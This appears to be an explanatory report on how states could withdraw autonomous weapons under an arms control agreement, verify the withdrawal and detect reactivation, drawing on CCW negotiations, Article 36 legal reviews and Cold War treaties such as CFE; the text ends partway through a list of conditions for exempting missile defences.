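# Withdrawing autonomous weapons under arms control: how withdrawal is verified and reactivation detected

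## What autonomous weapons are and what withdrawing them means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People launch it and choose where it searches for targets, but its sensors and software determine which vehicle, radar or person it strikes. Several armed forces already own such weapons, and an arms control agreement could require their withdrawal. Withdrawal means taking a weapon out of service by any method, from locking it in a depot to cutting it up.

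No treaty in force requires any state to withdraw autonomous weapons. States mainly discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, the parties gave their expert group two more years without settling whether its work will end in binding rules, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. The evidence on how a withdrawal would work therefore comes from proposals and from what states have done under agreements on tanks, bombers and missiles.

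### Who picks the target

The American definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon system that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Here, "engage" means attack. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group settled on similar wording in a non-binding text, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator and with loss of life as the result.

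In both versions, whether a weapon qualifies depends mainly on whether it selects its own target. A homing missile that chases the tank its gunner pointed at does not qualify, because the gunner selected the tank. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys itself on its target, does qualify. As the law professor Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the crew can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops emitting. Humans decided beforehand that radars of this kind are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be, but they did not choose which radar to hit.

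Attacks on groups of targets are hard to classify because they fall between the cases of the missile and the Harpy. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group put on record the understanding that a human has made the choice if the people carrying out the attack have themselves identified a particular formation. Under the same understanding, the weapon is autonomous if they have only named a class of objects and the system finds its own targets within that class.

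A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon whose operator chooses its targets and orders its attacks from a distance. For example, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that carries missiles, flies it from a ground station, picks each target and releases each weapon. The Reaper does not fire if its crew does nothing, whereas an autonomous weapon can.

By that test Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, although a sailor watches over it. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. A missile skimming the sea leaves only seconds to react, so in automatic mode the gun searches, tracks and fires by itself, and the sailor's role is to stop it. The American definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes such systems, which it calls operator-supervised. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive,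 requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack and fire at objects rather than people, as Phalanx does. In 2026 the White House told the department to review and update the directive.

It is less clear whether the CCW wording covers Phalanx, but on the chair's reading it probably does. The chair recorded that only a weapon's capabilities matter, not its purpose or primary function. Phalanx can shoot down an incoming missile without killing anyone, because the missile has nobody aboard, but it can also fire at crewed aircraft.

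A land mine can also kill without an operator. It reacts to weight or a tripwire and does not compare what it senses with any description of a target, so on most accounts it does not select targets. The distinction is partly one of convenience. The Department of Defense directive excludes mines, and the CCW has a separate protocol for them. A sea mine triggered by the engine noise of one class of ship is much harder to classify.

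The Kargu-2, a small rotor-driven attack drone from the Turkish company STM, raises a different difficulty because the parties disagree about the facts. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, by the drone researcher Kallenborn (2025), quotes United Nations experts on Libya's civil war, who alleged in March 2021 that a Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the reported attacks ran without a data link between operator and drone, which led some analysts to call the weapon fully autonomous. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can carry the technology. STM also disputes the label, saying that a human operator is meant to perform the drone's precision strikes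 from start to finish.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a drone that can attack on its own may still be flown by people who choose every target. The phrase "remotely engaged" fits either account. To find out which happened, an investigator would need evidence of the mode the drones flew in that day, such as their flight logs.

### One airframe, two categories

The same armed aircraft can be operated remotely on one flight and attack autonomously on the next. Kallenborn writes that lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a drone that operators otherwise control remotely, and that the two versions may look identical from outside. The Pentagon's rules provide for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. In semi-autonomous mode, a weapon attacks only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

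Products on the market show how small the differences in autonomy can be. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target, were mostly remote-controlled. An operator flew the drone until the final dive, when its guidance could stay locked on the chosen target even if the link failed. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as weapons that an operator only supervises. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. Just Security concludes that such a drone could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one.

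Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what one tests. The CCW's chair tests capability. The Pentagon tests intention, because it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. STM defends the Kargu-2 by pointing to practice, meaning how operators are supposed to fly it. Suppose a state owns 500 drones of one type, each able to find and attack targets alone. Under an agreement to withdraw its autonomous weapons, it withdraws 400 and keeps 100, which its crews fly by remote control. The state has done what it promised if weapons are judged by practice, since the 100 are remotely operated, but if they are judged by capability, a fifth of its autonomous weapons never left service.

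Capability is the safer test for a worried neighbour, but it covers many systems. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that earlier drafts of the CCW text covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the agreed version requires only that they operate together. The chair maintains that the meaning has not changed. Sari doubts this because, in a network where one sensor spots a target, a distant computer confirms it and whichever weapon is nearest fires, the combination that counts as the weapon system may differ from one attack to the next. This makes withdrawal harder to plan, since a state can store drones in a depot but not a combination that exists only during one attack.

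Many governments and campaigners would rather base the limit on meaningful human control, a proposed standard that requires a responsible human to understand an attack, decide on it and be able to stop it. States disagree about exactly what the standard should require.

### Arms control and verification

Arms control agreements limit states' weapons or how states use them. They can apply at any point in a weapon's life, according to the historical survey in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. Some aim to keep a technology from spreading, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Others ban making or stockpiling a weapon, as the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions do. Still others cap a weapon's numbers in peacetime or regulate only its use in war. Bans and caps can require withdrawal, because a state may already own more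 weapons than the agreement allows. Rules that cover only use don't require it, because a state could keep all its drones and change how it flies them.

Rivals seldom take such promises on trust, so they use verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations. Software engineers use the same word for checking that a program behaves as designed, and this is what the Pentagon means when it demands "verification and validation" of autonomous weapons. Verification of an arms control agreement usually starts from a baseline declaration, in which a state first lists the types, numbers and locations of its restricted systems. Other parties check the list with national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensors, and often through a treaty body, the organisation or joint commission that carries out inspections and handles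 disputes. Verification is different from a legal weapons review, in which a state examines whether its own new weapon would be lawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to carry out this review, but the state need not show anyone the result.

CNAS observes that the transparency that would reassure a competitor may also reveal weaknesses in one's own forces, so states resist it most when rivalry is sharpest, which is when they most need restraint. Inspections will therefore not reveal everything, and negotiators need some idea of how much is enough. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense who negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes him as saying that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States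 should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator the benefit.

Nitze's standard forgives small violations and makes speed the measure of the rest. Write *D* for the time that a rival needs to detect a return to service, *R* for the time it then needs to respond, and *T* for the reactivation time, which runs from the decision to reactivate until a militarily useful number of systems is ready. The standard holds when

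*D* + *R* ≤ *T*.

If detection took 30 days and an effective response 60 (both figures are assumptions), a withdrawal that the owner could undo in 45 days would fail, however honest the declaration and however many inspectors visited. The parties could fix this by inspecting more often, preparing the response in advance, or making the weapons slower to bring back. Deciding what is militarily useful means judging the neighbour's defences. For example, a neighbour that could fend off 50 drones but not 300 (also assumed figures) can tolerate inspectors who might miss 50.

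Mittelsteadt adds a more modest aim, which is to discourage cheating. Even a system that a determined cheat could fool may do this if the cheat cannot be sure of going undetected.

Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into this scheme because the restricted feature is mostly code, which leaves no visible marker. Inspectors can search for a nuclear weapons programme by looking for centrifuge cascades, but a simple autonomous weapon takes little more than basic programming skill, according to Kallenborn. He suggests that investigators focus on combat, examining downed drones and sensor records for signs that no human chose the target. That could work well for a rule on use, but for a withdrawal it comes too late by Nitze's standard, because a state whose drones are already attacking has already benefited from its violation.

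### What happens to a withdrawn weapon, and how it could come back

Decommissioning formally removes a system from service, but by itself it may change only the paperwork. The system ends up in one of four conditions, depending on what its owner does to it.

| Condition | What the owner does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Moves the complete weapon to a depot | A working weapon, away from its unit |
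| Disabled | Removes or blocks something the weapon cannot work without, such as its warhead or flight computer | A weapon that lacks one part |
| Converted | Alters the weapon so that it can no longer perform the restricted function | A machine that is still useful for something else |
| Destroyed | Damages the weapon by an agreed procedure so that nobody can use it again; some treaties call this elimination | Scrap |

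Converting an autonomous weapon to human control can leave almost no visible sign. For example, technicians can remove a drone's target-selection software without changing its airframe, and crews can keep flying it by remote control.

Reactivation means returning a withdrawn system, or its withdrawn autonomous function, to usable condition. A state can revive the hardware by taking drones out of the depot, replacing missing parts, testing them and recalling crews. Satellites or inspectors have some chance of noticing the resulting traffic. A state can also restore the autonomous function on airframes that never left service by loading a program or changing a setting, which may leave nothing to see. Building new systems is not strictly reactivation, because no withdrawn weapon returns, but the state's neighbours would face the same drones.

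Each condition blocks some of these routes and leaves others open. If the state in the invented example destroys all 400 withdrawn drones, nobody can reactivate them. But the 100 drones still in service can run any remaining copy of the software, and the factory may be able to replace the 400. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones. For a country with industry on that scale, 400 airframes are a small order, and losing them is a much smaller setback than losing a heavy bomber.

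Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how far cost, difficulty, time and the risk of detection hinder a state from undoing a withdrawal. It is also a property of the whole force more than of any single drone. A state in a hurry would switch the 100 drones back to autonomous attack, empty any depots it still had and start the production line on the same day, so its neighbour can face a shorter reactivation time than an estimate for any one route would suggest.

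## What existing international rules require

No international rule written for autonomous weapons is in force. The state in the invented example could therefore take its 400 withdrawn drones out of storage, load new software and park them beside their launchers without breaking any such rule. General law still applies to the drones. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, governs every attack, and many states must carry out a legal weapons review before they bring a new weapon into service. In 2026, governments left open whether that duty applies again when a state reactivates an old drone with different software.

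### The rules on attacks

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and may attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military.

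The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to it. But as Human Rights Watch points out in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), distinction is also customary law and binds every warring party.

These rules bind states and people, not machines. So whoever launches a Harpy, the Israeli drone that searches an area for radars, has to make the legal judgements beforehand, about targets nobody has found yet. The commander needs good reason to think that the drone's library of signals will not match a civilian radar. The commander must also estimate how many civilians could be near any radar in the search area, and must expect both judgements to hold until the drone strikes. These judgements are much easier to make over open sea than over a city.

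Many of the safeguards that governments have discussed make it easier for a commander to judge the outcomes of an attack in advance. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 working draft of the CCW's expert group (GGE on LAWS), states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out autonomously. Each limit narrows the range of outcomes that the commander has to foresee. States should also ensure that people can deactivate a system in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

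The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, believes such limits are not enough when the target is a person. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor may be unable to tell them from soldiers who are still fighting. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, made this point in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report, arguing that machines cannot read the signals of a situation as a human can. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants such use banned.

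The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example of the danger with other objects is a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. Unlike a tank, the bus changes status. It is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard and a protected object once it returns to its normal route, but it looks the same on both days. The ICRC's restriction appeared in earlier versions of the rolling text but not in the draft that the group circulated in July 2026.

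### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies in peacetime and begins while the weapon is still a design, much earlier than the rules on attacks apply. Each state reviews the weapon against every rule that binds it, so two states that have joined different treaties could review the same drone and reach different answers.

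Reviewers must decide whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances, so they can approve it with conditions. If a radar-hunting drone would be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a city, they could approve it only for use at sea. To set such conditions, they must know how the drone behaves where crews will use it. This is harder to establish for a program that has learned to recognise vehicles from thousands of images than for one that uses a fixed list of radar signals. The ICRC therefore wants states to test these systems in realistic and variable conditions and to make sure that target selection is adequately predictable.

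Article 36 binds only the protocol's parties. On 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that each state conducts reviews in line with its own obligations, and that accepting the expert group's wording was not an admission that it reflects customary law. The United States reviews new weapons under its own military regulations. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to remove these differences by making the expert group's whole text a binding treaty. Its statement *Box IV* (2026) therefore asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the part of the draft on legal reviews.

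### Guiding principles and human control

In 2016 the CCW parties decided to set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which is binding. Several restate existing law: humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, states must review new weapons, and people remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Others concern policy, such as the principle that rules should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. Only one bears on the storage of withdrawn weapons. Under it, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider physical security, hacking and the risk that terrorists could obtain them, but it does not limit which weapons a state may keep.

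The principles left open how much a human must do for responsibility to be real. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the provision on weapons reviews. In 2013 the British government was assuring the public that its weapons would always remain under human control, and the organisation asked what that control would have to consist of. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control in name only, such as that of a person who presses a button whenever a screen lights up, knowing nothing about the target.

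Human Rights Watch, which coordinated a global campaign for a treaty, divides the concept into three sets of elements:

- Decision-making: the operator understands the surroundings and how the system picks targets, and has enough time to think.
- Technology: the system behaves predictably and reliably, gives the operator the relevant information and lets a person intervene after activation.
- Operation: the user limits where and when the system operates and what it may attack.

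Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty that would ban developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The ban would also cover weapons that pick out people from data such as weight, heat or sound. States would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Because this duty would not be tied to particular machines, it would also apply to police forces and future technologies.

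American policy refers to human judgment rather than human control. Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept this wording, though the review that the White House ordered in 2026 could change it. A commander can exercise judgment once, when deciding to launch, whereas control suggests some influence over the weapon after launch. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, since the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

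| Weapon | Meaningful human control, with Human Rights Watch's elements | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper flown by its crew | Satisfied: the crew picks each target and can break off | Satisfied |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Doubtful: the sailor can stop the gun but has only seconds to understand what it is firing at | Satisfied: the directive expressly provides for supervised ship defences |
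| Harpy | Hard to satisfy: nobody sees the target before the drone dives | Possible: the commander's judgment at launch could be enough |

The American delegation has resisted combining the ideas of human judgment and human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the talks, the delegation objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the phrase then in the draft, was a new term that humanitarian law does not require. It also argued that states interpret such terms differently and that the group should spell out existing law instead.

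The final text uses "control and human judgement". Greece preferred the earlier wording but told the session it accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. A side event at the same session, listed by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, had "retreat from 'meaningful'" in its title. A state that promised in a withdrawal agreement to keep its remaining drones under meaningful human control would be relying on a term that the CCW's parties have not defined and that the largest military power among them does not accept as a legal term.

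### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the contents at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the United Nations. Besides defining autonomous weapons by capability, the report affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and lists prohibitions. It requires control and human judgement to ensure that the weapons' use complies with the law, and it specifies measures for exercising them. It also includes measures throughout a weapon's life so that people can understand its use and anticipated effects, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

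Italy noted that people may exercise the required control directly or indirectly. A commander who sets tight limits before launch could therefore claim to have exercised it. Türkiye went further and recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of an attack. The Harpy's owners could probably accept both statements.

The group weakened the text to reach consensus. Brazil complained that the final version had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier draft contained, and that it failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In August the ICRC had called that prohibition and the requirements on predictability and reliability essential, and had urged governments to keep them. The group therefore gave up part of what it had itself treated as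 core. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute, but still regarded the result as a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

The report is not binding, so a government that endorses it is legally obliged to follow only the parts that restate law already binding on it.

### The vote in New York and the mandate of 21 November

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The wording was firmer than a year earlier, when the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/57* had asked CCW states to work towards completing the group's text "with a view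 to future negotiations". Such resolutions are non-binding recommendations. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block negotiations despite the 163 votes in favour.

The Seventh Review Conference, the CCW's five-yearly meeting, opened in Geneva on 16 November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reported that seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Løvold, their schedule was 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. According to APR's *Killer robots*, also an NPR report, the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, and Russia delayed the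 first day by objecting to the agenda.

The parties reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. Anews reported that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused the verb "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop" instead, the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

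Supporters of a treaty mainly argue that it is urgent and that common rules are valuable. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the technology leaves no time for further discussion without a clear goal, and that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. New Zealand wanted a binding instrument because it would last and set the same obligations for everyone. Brazil ruled out a simple extension of the old mandate. The ICRC has an ethical reason as well as legal ones. Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, no matter how much the technology improves.

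Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It holds that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that autonomy could make war less harmful. The United States argued more narrowly, telling the preparatory meeting that the group had run out of time for difficult questions, including how existing law applies to these weapons in detail, and that these would need more sessions, specialist subgroups and exchanges of national practice. Israel voted with both in October and signalled before the conference that it would oppose binding rules. WGCU lists all three among the states that already develop and use semi-autonomous weapons, and such states would have the most to give up.

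Singapore argued that a treaty can hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stay outside it. Campaigners can point to the Ottawa Convention on land mines, which frustrated governments concluded after taking the talks out of the UN process. The United States did not join, but over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. In 2024, however, it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Stigma may discourage states outside a treaty from using a weapon, but it does not give anyone the right to enter their depots. An agreement that depends on inspected withdrawals needs the weapons' owners to join, so Singapore's objection is stronger here than against a simple ban on use.

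### Three drones under the present rules

**Drones in storage.** The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, so they do not cover a drone in storage. Article 36 applied when the state acquired the drone, and moving it to a depot does not require a new review. Even if the reviewers had found every possible use of the drone unlawful, the state could not use it, but Article 36 would not require the state to destroy it. No rule on autonomous weapons prevents the 400 drones in the invented example from staying in their depot for decades.

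**A drone whose autonomous mode is switched off.** When a crew flies one of the 100 remaining drones by remote control, the crew and its commanders must follow the same rules on attacks as a Reaper's crew. They can verify each target on their screens, which makes the rules easier to follow. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon on these flights under the expert group's capability test. This classification has few consequences, because the group's report is not binding and a crew that chooses every target satisfies any plausible demand for human judgement.

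Whether the owner may lawfully switch autonomous attack back on depends on what the earlier review covered. If the reviewers examined autonomous attack as well as remote control, the owner has met its duty under Article 36 and can change the setting immediately. If they approved the drone only as a remotely operated weapon, autonomous attack has not yet been reviewed under Article 36, and a party to the protocol should review it before the first such mission.

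Suppose a state takes a drone out of storage, loads a new target-selection program and sends it back to its unit. On the better reading of Article 36, a party to the protocol must conduct a new review if the program changes what the drone can attack or how it chooses targets. The review must determine whether the *employment* of a weapon would be unlawful, and what an autonomous drone does when employed depends on its program. If the old program matched radar signals and the new one recognises vehicles by camera, the earlier reviewers may have established that the drone would not mistake an airport's radar for a military one, but they never considered whether it could mistake an ambulance for an army truck. Article 36 also covers a new "means or method of warfare", so the age of the airframe does not by itself rule out a new review. Putting the drone back into service with a new way of choosing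 targets is also "adoption" in the ordinary sense of the word.

Under the December draft, states should likewise review any modification that has a significant impact on how an existing system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This would cover the camera program but not a repaired battery gauge or a better map.

On the opposing reading, Article 36 covers only new weapons, and a drone that passed its review years ago is an old weapon with an update. The practical argument for this reading is that armed forces change software all the time, and a duty to review every change would either paralyse them or turn the review into a formality. The draft seems to support this reading too. Its clause on modifications uses "should" and belongs to a list of things that states ought to do "in addition to their legal obligations", which suggests that existing law does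 not require the review of modified weapons. Governments also failed to agree on the matter in September. France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the report, and the United States counted "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed" among the questions for which the group needed more time.

The practical worry is legitimate, but requiring review only for modifications with a significant impact answers it. The argument from the draft's wording would also make the ordinary legal review of new systems optional, because that review is in the same list under the same heading. But Article 36 has required it of parties to the protocol since the 1970s. Despite the failure to agree, the American phrase implies that some modifications need review, though it leaves open which ones. In any case, a gap in a non-binding report cannot reduce a treaty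 obligation. The opposing reading is stronger for states outside the protocol, because they can argue that their obligations come only from custom, and a customary duty to review modified weapons is much harder to demonstrate.

If technicians do not modify the drone, its earlier legal review still stands. However, the reviewers assessed the drone against the rules that bound the state at the time. If the state has since joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, it must comply with that treaty regardless of what the review concluded.

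Even on the stricter reading of Article 36, which requires a new review, the review would do little to help a worried neighbouring state. The reviewing state can keep the result to itself. It can also review the new program while the drones are still in storage, because Article 36 applies from the study stage onwards. The review would then not delay reactivation or give the neighbour any warning.

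### Possession, stockpiles and inspection

The expert group's December draft included a paragraph on possessing autonomous weapons. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any that could not be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these once they no longer needed them. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its report.

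The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that day's session, records his explanation. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He therefore dropped the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but did not block the text.

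The clause would have done less for a withdrawal than its wording suggests, because it covered only weapons that can never be used lawfully. That excluded a radar-hunting drone that is lawful over open sea, and it would probably have excluded the example's 400 drones as well. The clause was mainly useful as a precedent, since it combined a limit on stockpiles with a duty to destroy weapons.

Other treaties go much further. Human Rights Watch lists the conventions on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which ban development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. They are based on the view that banning use alone is not enough for an unacceptable weapon. The CCW's best-known success, its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, is weaker. The protocol, adopted before any army had used such a weapon, bans use and transfer but does not mention possession.

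Read literally, the leading proposals for autonomous weapons would not oblige a state to get rid of the weapons it already has. The prohibition that the ICRC wanted to add in August would make it illegal to "develop and use" weapons that target people, and Human Rights Watch's proposed ban covers development, production and use. Negotiators who want existing weapons withdrawn would have to add that duty.

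No existing rule specific to autonomous weapons requires states to declare the types, numbers or locations of those they own. The closest provision in the December draft is a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United States has offered to discuss how states apply the law to these weapons and described such exchanges as a way to build confidence. India would welcome similar discussions within the expert group. These talks could show a neighbour how a state reviews its weapons, but not how many it has.

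No treaty body has the right to inspect autonomous weapons. Under the December draft, states would investigate incidents through their own internal mechanisms. In one of the reservations of 4 September, Türkiye recorded that nothing in the report should be read as requiring a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can differ by only a few files, so a state that holds to this position could open every hangar to inspectors and still withhold the evidence they need.

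## Deciding which systems to withdraw and declaring them

The choice of which weapons to withdraw largely determines whether anyone can verify the withdrawal, because a few files can be the only difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely operated one. A rule based on what inspectors can see is easy to check, but it makes states give up weapons that nobody was worried about. Limiting the rule to autonomy lets states keep more of their weapons but makes compliance much harder to check.

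### Where to draw the line

The broadest rule would cover every armed vehicle without a crew, including remotely operated ones such as the Reaper. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered such a ban straightforward to verify. They were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of experts who want limits on these weapons. Most uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew, so an inspector can tell them from piloted ones by looking. CNAS describes a narrower ban on all small armed drones, however simple their software, for states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people. Similarly, several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles whatever they carried, because the negotiators' real concern was the nuclear warhead, which is hard to see.

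A state would have to give up its own Reapers to be rid of its neighbour's Harpies, which makes agreement difficult. According to the CNAS survey, a weapon's military value matters most in whether states accept limits on it, and weapons that many states own are harder to control because more governments have to agree. Armed drones are both militarily valuable and widely owned. Complete bans have generally held better than partial rules, but many of the successful ones cover weapons that armies could do without, such as blinding lasers and exploding bullets.

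Under a narrower rule, states would withdraw only weapons able to attack autonomously. This addresses the actual worry and matches the expert group's capability test. But Gubrud and Altmann warned that converting a semi-autonomous weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch if it already finds and tracks targets and waits only for a human's signal to attack. A remotely controlled vehicle with advanced sensors and general-purpose computers might one day need only new software to gain such abilities. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They took some comfort from testing, because a militarily potent autonomous weapon would need extensive trials in fully autonomous operation, and a state would struggle to hide those on a large scale. This helps much less with withdrawals than with states that have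 yet to develop the weapon, because the owner of a withdrawn weapon tested its autonomous mode before the agreement existed.

Small differences in wording also affect which weapons a capability rule covers. The expert group's wording includes the verb "identify", which the American definition lacks. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair added a subparagraph to answer concerns that "identify" would narrow the text. An owner could argue that its drone does not belong on the withdrawal list because it dives at anything hot and about the size of a truck, without identifying the target. The ICRC urged the group not to weaken the description, since every later provision depends on it. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a treaty could exclude very simple weapons by name, so that proximity fuses, mines and heat-seeking missiles would fall outside it however its verbs were interpreted.

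The rule could instead cover only autonomous weapons that target people. After the November conference the ICRC again called for a ban on these and on unpredictable systems, with restrictions on the rest, Anews reported. Owners would lose little, because they could keep weapons like the Harpy that hunt equipment. CNAS also finds that bans on new weapons work better when they are based on a weapon's intended effect, as the ban on blinding lasers is, than on technical details. This may be the best choice for a rule on use, but it is the hardest to apply to a withdrawal, because what a drone hunts can depend on the target library its crew loads, and the same airframe and camera might search for tanks one day and infantry the next.

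Finally, negotiators could leave the weapons legal and limit how many a state keeps, or where. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed by the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, did both. It aimed to remove the capability for surprise attack between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep up to 20,000 battle tanks in that area, with at most 16,500 in active units and the rest in registered storage. In a central zone that included Germany and Poland, each alliance could have at most 7,500 tanks in active units.

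Numerical limits suit Nitze's standard, which tolerates small violations. The rules are complicated, but CNAS notes that complicated rules have worked in treaties that had few parties and governed peacetime holdings. However, a cap implies that small numbers of the weapons are acceptable, and the ICRC disagrees for weapons that target people. Geographic limits are much less useful for drones than for tanks. Zones gave warning time because tank armies are slow and conspicuous. A hundred drones of 120 kilograms each (an assumed weight) weigh 12 tonnes, while the CFE Treaty's threshold for a single tracked battle tank was 16.5 tonnes. A few lorries could carry the drones into a forbidden zone overnight.

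The most workable rule for rivals who want a withdrawal they can check would probably combine a list of drone types by name, a count of every drone of a listed type, and a cap on the number that may stay in service. It would rely on a clause from the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), under which all versions of a listed type of tank count as that type. If the same clause covered drones, every airframe of a type would count as soon as one version could attack autonomously, and nobody would have to prove what a particular flight computer contains. The drawback is that the limits would also apply to states that bought the type only to fly it remotely.

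### Exempting defences against incoming projectiles

A capability rule would also catch Phalanx, and navies are unlikely to sail without their last defence against missiles. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore exempt strictly defensive systems where people's safety is at stake and human reactions are too slow. They attach conditions:

- The system defends a vehicle or place with people in it.
- It engages incoming projectiles, such as missiles and shells, and never people.
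- An accountable person supervises it.
- If there is time for a human decision, it waits, and it fires by itself only when safety compels it.
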